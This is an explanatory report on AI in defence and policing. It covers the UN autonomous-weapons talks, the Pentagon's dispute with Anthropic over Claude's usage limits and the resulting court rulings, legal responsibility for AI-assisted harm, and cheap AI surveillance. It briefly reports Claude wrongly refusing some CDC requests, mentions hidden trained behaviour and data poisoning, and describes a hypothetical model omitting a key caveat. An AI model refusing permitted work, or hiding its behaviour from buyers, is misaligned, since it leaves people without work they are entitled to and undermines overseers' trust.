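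Russia delayed the conference from the first morning by objecting to observers taking part. In the early hours of November 21, the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, after some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* calls the result watered down, while the Swiss chair called it a significant achievement. The expert group that drafts the text may recommend making it a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but that would again need consensus.

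The United States therefore got a shorter timetable than it wanted but avoided any commitment to binding rules. The states that wanted a treaty got a drafting process rather than another round of general discussion, but no assurance about what it will produce. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so they wouldn't lead to rules for the warehouse model, where a person still orders the strike.

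The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to start work the following Monday. Some observers told Reuters that states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, where no single country could block a treaty. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty this way. The United States and Russia have joined neither.

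## May the company that supplies a model restrict how the state uses it?

While governments debated treaties and defence bills, a company's terms of service contained some of the most specific limits on military use of a language model. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Department of Defense tried to exclude the company from government work, and two courts have reached different conclusions about whether it could. An American supplier is currently free to refuse a sale, but if it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, the department may treat that training as a security risk.

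### Four ways to restrict use

A supplier can restrict use through contract terms, trained refusals, technical controls or monitoring. On an ordinary commercial service these work together. If someone asks Claude for help making a nerve agent, the model should refuse, a separate filter may block the exchange, and Anthropic can close the account.

A supplier is much less able to enforce its restrictions on a classified network, where it usually hands over a copy of the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes this arrangement in detail for Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security agencies. Once Anthropic has delivered the model, it can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk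 score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Contract terms still apply on such a network, but the supplier is unlikely to learn of a breach. This was true of Anthropic's two exclusions, which Lin calls a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

Trained refusals stay with the model on a closed network, but they are imprecise. A model can refuse to "track every protester in Portland", but a surveillance programme might instead send it thousands of individually harmless requests to extract names and addresses from documents. Training can also make a model refuse legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

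A supplier can also withhold the next version. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it, which lets the department check whether the new model refuses tasks the old one performed.

### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

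In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

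Claude's reported use in the Caracas raid made the dispute worse. Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, said an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor questions that challenged Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the raid. Lin found nothing in the record showing what concerned the executive, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

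On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

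Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The legal site Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025. The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

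Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because challenges under the second law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court reasoned that the financial risk to one company weighed less than the harm of having judges manage military technology during a war.

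### Two laws, two rulings

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, so it doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The department had also skipped required steps. It never explained what milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

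Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael had complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought officials couldn't really fear sabotage from Anthropic, because they were still negotiating with it and government agencies had since begun to use its newer model, Mythos.

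On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on section 4713, which concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. As National Law Review explains, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its reasons don't matter. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

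| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Were milder measures available? | The department failed to consider them properly | Not reasonably; it could choose a "clean break" |
| Did Anthropic need a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterwards was enough |
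| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |

The two readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, but the findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the department kept pursuing a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence that the private disagreement had bothered officials much less than the public one.

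Part of the difference is that Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on outside business. A contract dispute explains why the department would stop using Claude, but not why a company that sells boots to the army should be forbidden to buy Claude for its accountants. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his order.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, argued that "otherwise manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts and should cover only similar ones, meaning deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

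Henderson's reading seems better. Suppliers of large language models routinely train them to refuse some requests, so on the majority's view all of these suppliers manipulate their products, and the department can choose which to exclude. The majority's concern about hidden behaviour is more persuasive, because a buyer can't reliably find a refusal it doesn't know to look for. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The data-poisoning experiments support her point, but the point applies equally to every supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model.

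On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on November 20, the court had not decided and neither side had announced a settlement.

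Both rulings are in effect for now. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the measures she struck down, while the department can use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own contracts. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in work for other customers.

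### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The department's other main suppliers accepted its formula, with different additions. News reports in February said that Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems. The reports did not mention any exclusions like Anthropic's.

OpenAI made its deal hours after Trump's order. It said publicly that its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it published was looser, allowing "all lawful purposes" and barring the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance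 of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

OpenAI also said it would run the model through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve security-cleared employees. If this works as described, OpenAI will see more of how the department uses its model than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Outsiders can't determine whether he is right, because OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract.

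Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the parties agree that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the terms give Google no right to veto lawful operations and require it to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks, so the exclusions are closer to a statement of intent than to a restriction Google could enforce.

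### What "lawful use" leaves open

The department already has to obey the law, so a lawful-use clause adds little protection. It mainly leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, sometimes in classified opinions. A supplier that disagreed would have to find out about the use and then be willing to sue one of its largest customers.

The permitted uses also expand when the rules loosen. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken its limits. This could soon matter because Trump has ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. A supplier without such a term would have to accept whatever the new version allows.

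Some uses are lawful mainly because legislators haven't dealt with them yet. In the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, asked to support Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and argued that existing surveillance law is inadequate. A lawful-use clause also doesn't address reliability, since an officer may lawfully give a model a task that it does badly.

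### Facial recognition and the police

Police have faced such restrictions for longer. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon banned police from using its face-matching software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell facial recognition to US police until a national law governed it. In 2024 Microsoft barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, for facial recognition.

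A police department has far less bargaining power than the Pentagon, so it mostly has to accept such terms or buy elsewhere. Many departments turned to Clearview AI and other specialist companies, which went on selling face matching to police, so the bans probably affected who supplied the technology more than how much police used it.

Suppliers can also drop restrictions they have adopted. In 2019 Axon followed its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list. Axon was free to end the restriction without asking the people whose faces the cameras would scan.

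### Who should decide?

The argument for government control is mainly about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that embeds its product in military systems and then keeps a "private veto" over lawful operations.

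As an example of such a veto, Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. No commander could sensibly wait for that call during a missile attack. People who sympathise with Anthropic's restrictions might also object to those imposed by a supplier with other views. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

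A supplier's best argument for restricting use is that it understands its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Aircraft makers set a maximum load, and nobody regards that as a veto over the air force. Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons rested largely on this argument. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes", and the erratic results of crisis simulations give him some support. The argument also implies that the exclusion should end once tests show that a model is reliable enough.

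This argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but the company would presumably still object if a model became very good at compiling files on citizens. To restrict surveillance, it therefore has to rely on the ordinary freedom to decline work. Neither ruling takes that freedom away, though the D.C. Circuit's makes it riskier to exercise. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

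The EFF supported Anthropic in court too, but argues that statute, rather than company policy, should protect privacy. A statute binds every agency regardless of which model it uses, and it doesn't lapse when a company changes management or needs the revenue. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from using Gemini, Grok or ChatGPT. The main objection is that Congress may take years to act, and a supplier's refusal can at least cause delay and publicity in the meantime.

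The EFF's position on surveillance seems right, because a supplier has no special expertise in deciding what the state may do to its citizens. But a supplier should be able to set limits based on reliability, as long as it discloses them. It could list every category of request it has trained the model to refuse, give notice before a new version changes the list, and never require the department to call it during an operation. The department could then test for those refusals, plan around them or choose another model. The record before Lin contains no sign that the department considered asking Anthropic for such a list before declaring the company a risk.

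## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision does harm?

If the Department of Defense had obtained Claude on the terms it wanted and the model had contributed to a mistaken air strike, Anthropic could have blamed the department for how it used the model, and the department could have blamed Anthropic for how the model behaved. Some philosophers argue that when software contributes to a killing, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. A party can usually be held legally responsible, but it is more often a government than a person, and the victims may have no court where they can bring a claim.

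Suppose a language model summarises twelve intelligence reports about a house. Most place a militia leader there, but according to one, the informant behind the others hasn't seen the house for three weeks. The summary leaves this out. An analyst checks each claim against the passage it cites, finds them all accurate and approves the summary. A commander orders a strike. The militia leader has already left, and the strike kills a family of six.

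### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine contributes to harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His first premise is that we can fairly blame people only for what they control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, who has control depends on the manual. The operator is responsible for the harm if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

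Matthias argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility fails for learning machines, because their behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could foresee. His example is an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss an important meeting. He also assumes that society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the work. He concludes that society must either find a new way of assigning responsibility or blame people for things they couldn't control.

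In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, which he considers the least we owe an enemy. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. In his view, the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the buyer of the risk or couldn't predict the machine's choice, and neither is the commander if the machine really chose its own target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

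The strike on the house is different, because people approved the summary and ordered the attack. But Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains when a person relies on an AI's analysis to decide, as when a pilot fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile. Matthias's premise about learning fits this case less well, because a model on a closed network usually stays the same until the supplier replaces it. His point about prediction still holds, because nobody could have predicted which caveat the model would drop.

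### Is there really a gap?

Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that whoever deploys a partly autonomous machine remains responsible for what it does. Sparrow had compared such machines to child soldiers, who act independently but are too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he armed. A commander may not control which target a machine picks, but still decides whether to expose people to that risk.

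They do accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have given the costs and dangers. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, there may be no one to blame. This reasoning works for a system that someone has tested against an agreed standard. But if nobody has decided how often the summary tool may drop a caveat, or measured how often it does, the official who approved it can't yet blame the six deaths on bad luck.

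Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person accept responsibility in advance, as a kind of "blank check". The person's consent partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness. The arrangement could settle who resigns or apologises, but volunteering to take responsibility is not grounds for a criminal conviction.

Another reply is that many people are responsible. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to shrug off the death, and he owes the parents an explanation. Kiener argues that anyone who helps to cause a harm they had a duty to guard against also owes an explanation, even if others share that duty. The developer, the analyst and the commander would therefore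 all owe one to the victims' relatives.

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, Oimann (2023) objects that such replies often miss the narrower question of whether the weapon's users can be blamed for the outcome. A developer's responsibility for the design doesn't answer that question. Kiener seems right about what the relatives are owed, but an army could give them five sincere explanations without punishing anyone.

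A third group holds that the gap is one of proof, because someone was at fault and better records would show who. Oimann cites Dan Saxon's argument that recordings made by autonomous drones could make individual crimes easier to establish. She objects that tracing the causes of an event isn't the same as deciding who is morally responsible for it. That is a good objection when a weapon picks its own targets, but it has less force for decision-support systems, because people made a decision at each step and their fault depends on what they knew and could have checked. For these systems, the gap is mostly one of proof, and criminal laws that don't punish carelessness widen it.

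### States and soldiers

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do in breach of the protocol, and customary law has a similar rule. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to identify one culprit. State responsibility avoids this problem, because the analyst and the commander both worked for the state and the caveat was in its own files. The state is responsible only if there was a breach, and an honest mistake after every feasible check isn't one. But if the force had a day to spare and nobody read twelve reports, it would struggle to show that it had taken the precautions the law requires.

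Enforcing that responsibility is difficult. Victims generally can't sue a foreign state over its military operations, so their own government has to take up the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have consented. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, almost 19 years after Ugandan troops left. In American courts, the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. US forces can offer relatives a condolence payment but don't have to.

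Individuals are harder to hold responsible because most war crimes require intent. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. By default, a person must mean to cause a consequence or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as near-certainty. The commander believed that the house contained a militia leader and didn't know about the family, so he committed no war crime under the statute.

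*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's view that an accident caused by an autonomous weapon is no different from one caused by a human soldier, which isn't a crime either. For Heller, an accountability gap caused by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

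The existing gap in accountability is large. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) attributes the mistake to overreliance on data. An Air Force review found no violation of law, and the Defense Department punished nobody. After US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the department disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted none, because it found that they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital.

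The answer could change if the commander knew that the tool had dropped caveats before earlier mistaken strikes. Coco gives the similar example of a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters. The UN tribunal that convicted Stanislav Galić accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's test is stricter, so it might acquit a commander whom the tribunal would have convicted.

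Command responsibility has a lower threshold. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But someone must first have committed a crime, and the analyst only made a mistake. Scharf and Bazzy therefore want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers and procurement officers, as well as commanders, could then be liable for what the systems do. They also propose liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

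The "digital subordinates" idea has serious problems. A crime requires a mental state, and Coco reports that most scholars reject the idea that AI can be criminally responsible. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. A procurement officer rarely has effective control over anyone's strikes. Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal is more workable, since it depends on what a person actually knew. Governments that want to punish officials who recklessly approve an untested system for targeting could create a specific offence for that conduct.

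In the meantime, ordinary military discipline is the most suitable way to hold the analyst responsible. Neglecting one's duties is an offence under US military law, and an analyst who was ordered to read the underlying reports but didn't could be guilty of it.

| | What they knew | What they could have checked | Liability that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Models sometimes omit qualifications | How often its own model does so | A contract claim by the government |
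| Official who approved the tool | The test results, if there were any | Its omissions, in a trial against human summaries | Discipline |
| Analyst | The summary and the passages it cited | All twelve reports, in perhaps an hour | Discipline, or a charge of neglecting duty |
| Commander | A summary that an analyst had approved | How old the sources were, and whether anyone had read them all | Discipline, or a war crime if he knew much more |
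| State | Everything in its files | Whatever was feasible in the time | Compensation for a breach of the law of war |

### The supplier

Product liability normally makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. American military suppliers have a defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. A supplier is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about but the government didn't.

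This defence fits a commercial language model poorly, since the government is unlikely to have approved a precise specification for how the model handles caveats. But the relatives of people killed in combat face another barrier. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, reasoning that Congress didn't want any duty of care towards people harmed in combat. In the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro says that the military could sue its supplier but the victim has no real legal recourse.

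Suppliers to city police can't normally use the *Boyle* defence, which protects federal procurement. However, American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is clearer, because it explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and compensates people for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for loss of liberty alone.

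### A wrongful arrest

Suppose an AI model summarises twelve police reports about a robbery and leaves out a witness's remark that she wasn't sure she recognised the suspect. A sergeant approves the summary, a detective swears to its contents, and a judge issues an arrest warrant. The suspect spends two nights in jail. The detective didn't know about the remark, but could have found it in minutes by reading the witness's statement.

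Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so this isn't perjury even though the detective was under oath. It could still damage the detective's career. According to Police1, Eric Atstupenas warned police chiefs that if an officer's credibility is compromised, prosecutors may have to disclose that in later cases or may stop calling the officer as a witness.

The man can sue the detective for violating his constitutional rights, but qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. Under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), an officer loses that protection if no reasonably competent officer would have thought there were grounds for a warrant. The detective will answer that competent officers rely on colleagues' work all the time. The detective will probably win unless the man can show recklessness.

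A city can't claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), it isn't liable merely because it employs the officer. The man must show that a policy or custom of the city caused the violation. If the police chief had switched off the tool's review safeguards, as several departments did with Draft One, or had ignored repeated similar errors, the man would have a plausible claim.

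Lawsuits over harm from AI-assisted decisions can succeed. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a faulty face match, and in 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based solely on face matches. Governments usually pay even when the plaintiff sues the officer. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments had paid 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in police misconduct cases.

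In England the man could sue the chief constable, who is liable for officers' wrongful acts under the Police Act 1996. He wouldn't have to prove carelessness, because the police must show that the arresting officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion. But in *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that an officer could rely on a Police National Computer entry that turned out to be wrong. Police would probably make the same argument about an AI summary. A court should be slower to accept it, since a summary is the model's interpretation of a file and the file itself was available. If the claim failed, the man might still get compensation under the Data Protection Act 2018, which requires police to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. EU states must offer a similar remedy.

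### What general-purpose systems add

A human assistant could also leave a caveat out of a summary, but general-purpose AI makes it harder to show that anyone was at fault, partly because its prose is so persuasive. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A fluent, confident summary may mislead an analyst, and it also makes the analyst's reliance on it look more reasonable to a court.

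Narrow tools leave better evidence of what people knew. The Israeli army reportedly knew Lavender's error rate, and a prosecutor could use that figure to argue that officers had accepted a known risk. If nobody has measured how often a language model drops caveats, everyone can truthfully say they didn't know. This rewards agencies for not testing, unless courts and disciplinary boards treat the failure to test as a fault in itself.

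Investigators can't rely on the model's explanation of why it left out the caveat. They also can't properly rerun the request if an update has replaced the version that wrote the summary. Even with the same version, an error that occurs in one run out of 20 has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 reruns. Investigators would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Many small uses of AI can feed a single decision. One model might translate an informant's words, another might turn them into a report, and others might merge the reports, summarise them and draft the target file. If each of these five steps keeps a caveat 95% of the time, the caveat reaches the commander only 77% of the time. A different person may have approved each output, with good reason to think that step was routine. Relins and Birks warn that the combined effect of such "low-stakes" uses can be greater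 than that of one prominent system, and much harder to audit.

Criminal law deals badly with this because it requires one person with a guilty mind, and each of the five knew only a part. The organisation chose to connect the five steps, and only it could have tested them together. It should therefore have to compensate the victims without requiring them to prove which step failed. It should also name one senior official for each such chain, with the power to stop it and a duty to explain to the victims or their relatives what went wrong.

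## What changes when AI replaces officers, analysts and soldiers?

Officers, analysts and soldiers can refuse to carry out an unlawful order, for which they would share the blame. Governments have needed large numbers of them to use force and to read what agencies collect, so the possibility of refusal has limited what leaders could do, even where the law was weak. General-purpose AI can already do this reading at very low cost, and American law restricts how agencies obtain data more than what they do with it afterwards. Losing the human check on unlawful orders is still mostly a future possibility, since no state has handed its police or army over to machines.

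### The cost of reading

Suppose a million people each write or say 5,000 tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word, so these people produce about 3.75 billion words a day. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 250,000 hours, or about 31,000 eight-hour shifts. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, so the job would have occupied about a third of them every day. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the reading would cost $7.5 million a day.

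A model would have to read 5 billion tokens a day. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model, so the reading would cost $5,000 a day. Writing a 50-token note on each person would add $250. Some rival models cost a tenth as much.

Computers have searched messages for keywords for decades, but a language model can also answer questions that a keyword search can't, such as which people are losing patience with the government or who might lend a protester a car. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that AGI would let governments assess a nearly limitless amount of surveillance data. The arithmetic suggests that a cheap model can already do a crude version of this without AGI.

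If an AI model screened a million people each day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false leads a day. Checking each one for half an hour would take about 63 eight-hour shifts, so a careful agency would still need dozens of analysts. A government that only wanted to frighten its critics could skip these checks.

### Location data, by warrant or by purchase

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, but courts had long held that people lose its protection for information they give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records, ruling that police need a warrant to get seven or more days of these records from a phone company.

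The Supreme Court went further in June 2026, when six of its nine justices held that police had carried out a search by making Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union around the time it was robbed. Police had a warrant, and obtained Okello Chatrie's name and about two hours of his movements. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the government had argued that two hours was brief and that users had chosen to share their location. The six justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the ruling wouldn't change the outcome for Chatrie.

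Police had demanded the data in both cases, but agencies can also buy it. Apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell that data. In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) found that buyers ranged from the Department of Homeland Security to local police departments, and that most government bodies that had considered the question thought buying was a valid way around the Constitution's limits. Courts had not yet decided whether *Carpenter* restricts such purchases when Rahbar (2022) examined them in *Laundering Data*.

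Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* recounts an analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Nobody would call it constitutional if police without a warrant paid your landlord $100 for a spare key and walked in. Agencies can answer that data brokers sell to anyone, so police who buy from them are only doing what an advertiser may do.

*Chatrie* weakens that answer. The majority rejected the idea that people give up their constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms, and Justice Neil Gorsuch would have treated the records as Chatrie's own papers. But the majority also wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", so government lawyers can still argue that buying it is different. Congress could settle the question by requiring a warrant whether police demand the information or buy it.

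AI makes purchased phone location data more useful. A file of coordinates means little until someone works out which ones mark a mosque, a clinic or a union office, and a model can do that for every phone in a city.

### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target writes to an American, the agencies also get the American's side of the conversation, and the FBI can search for it without a warrant.

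Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, but orders already in force continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, and in November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In April the House voted to renew the law until 2029 and have FBI lawyers approve searches for Americans, but the Senate refused to take up the bill. Some senators want to attach a renewal to a larger bill such as the NDAA, while civil liberties groups want a separate vote on requiring a warrant.

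The searches have a poor record. *Congress Must End Warrantless Spying Program* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, on searches for 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI's count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but the actual fall may be smaller. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found a filtering tool that ran searches the FBI didn't track. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) describes a sharp rise last year in "sensitive" searches, which look for the messages of journalists and of political and religious organisations.

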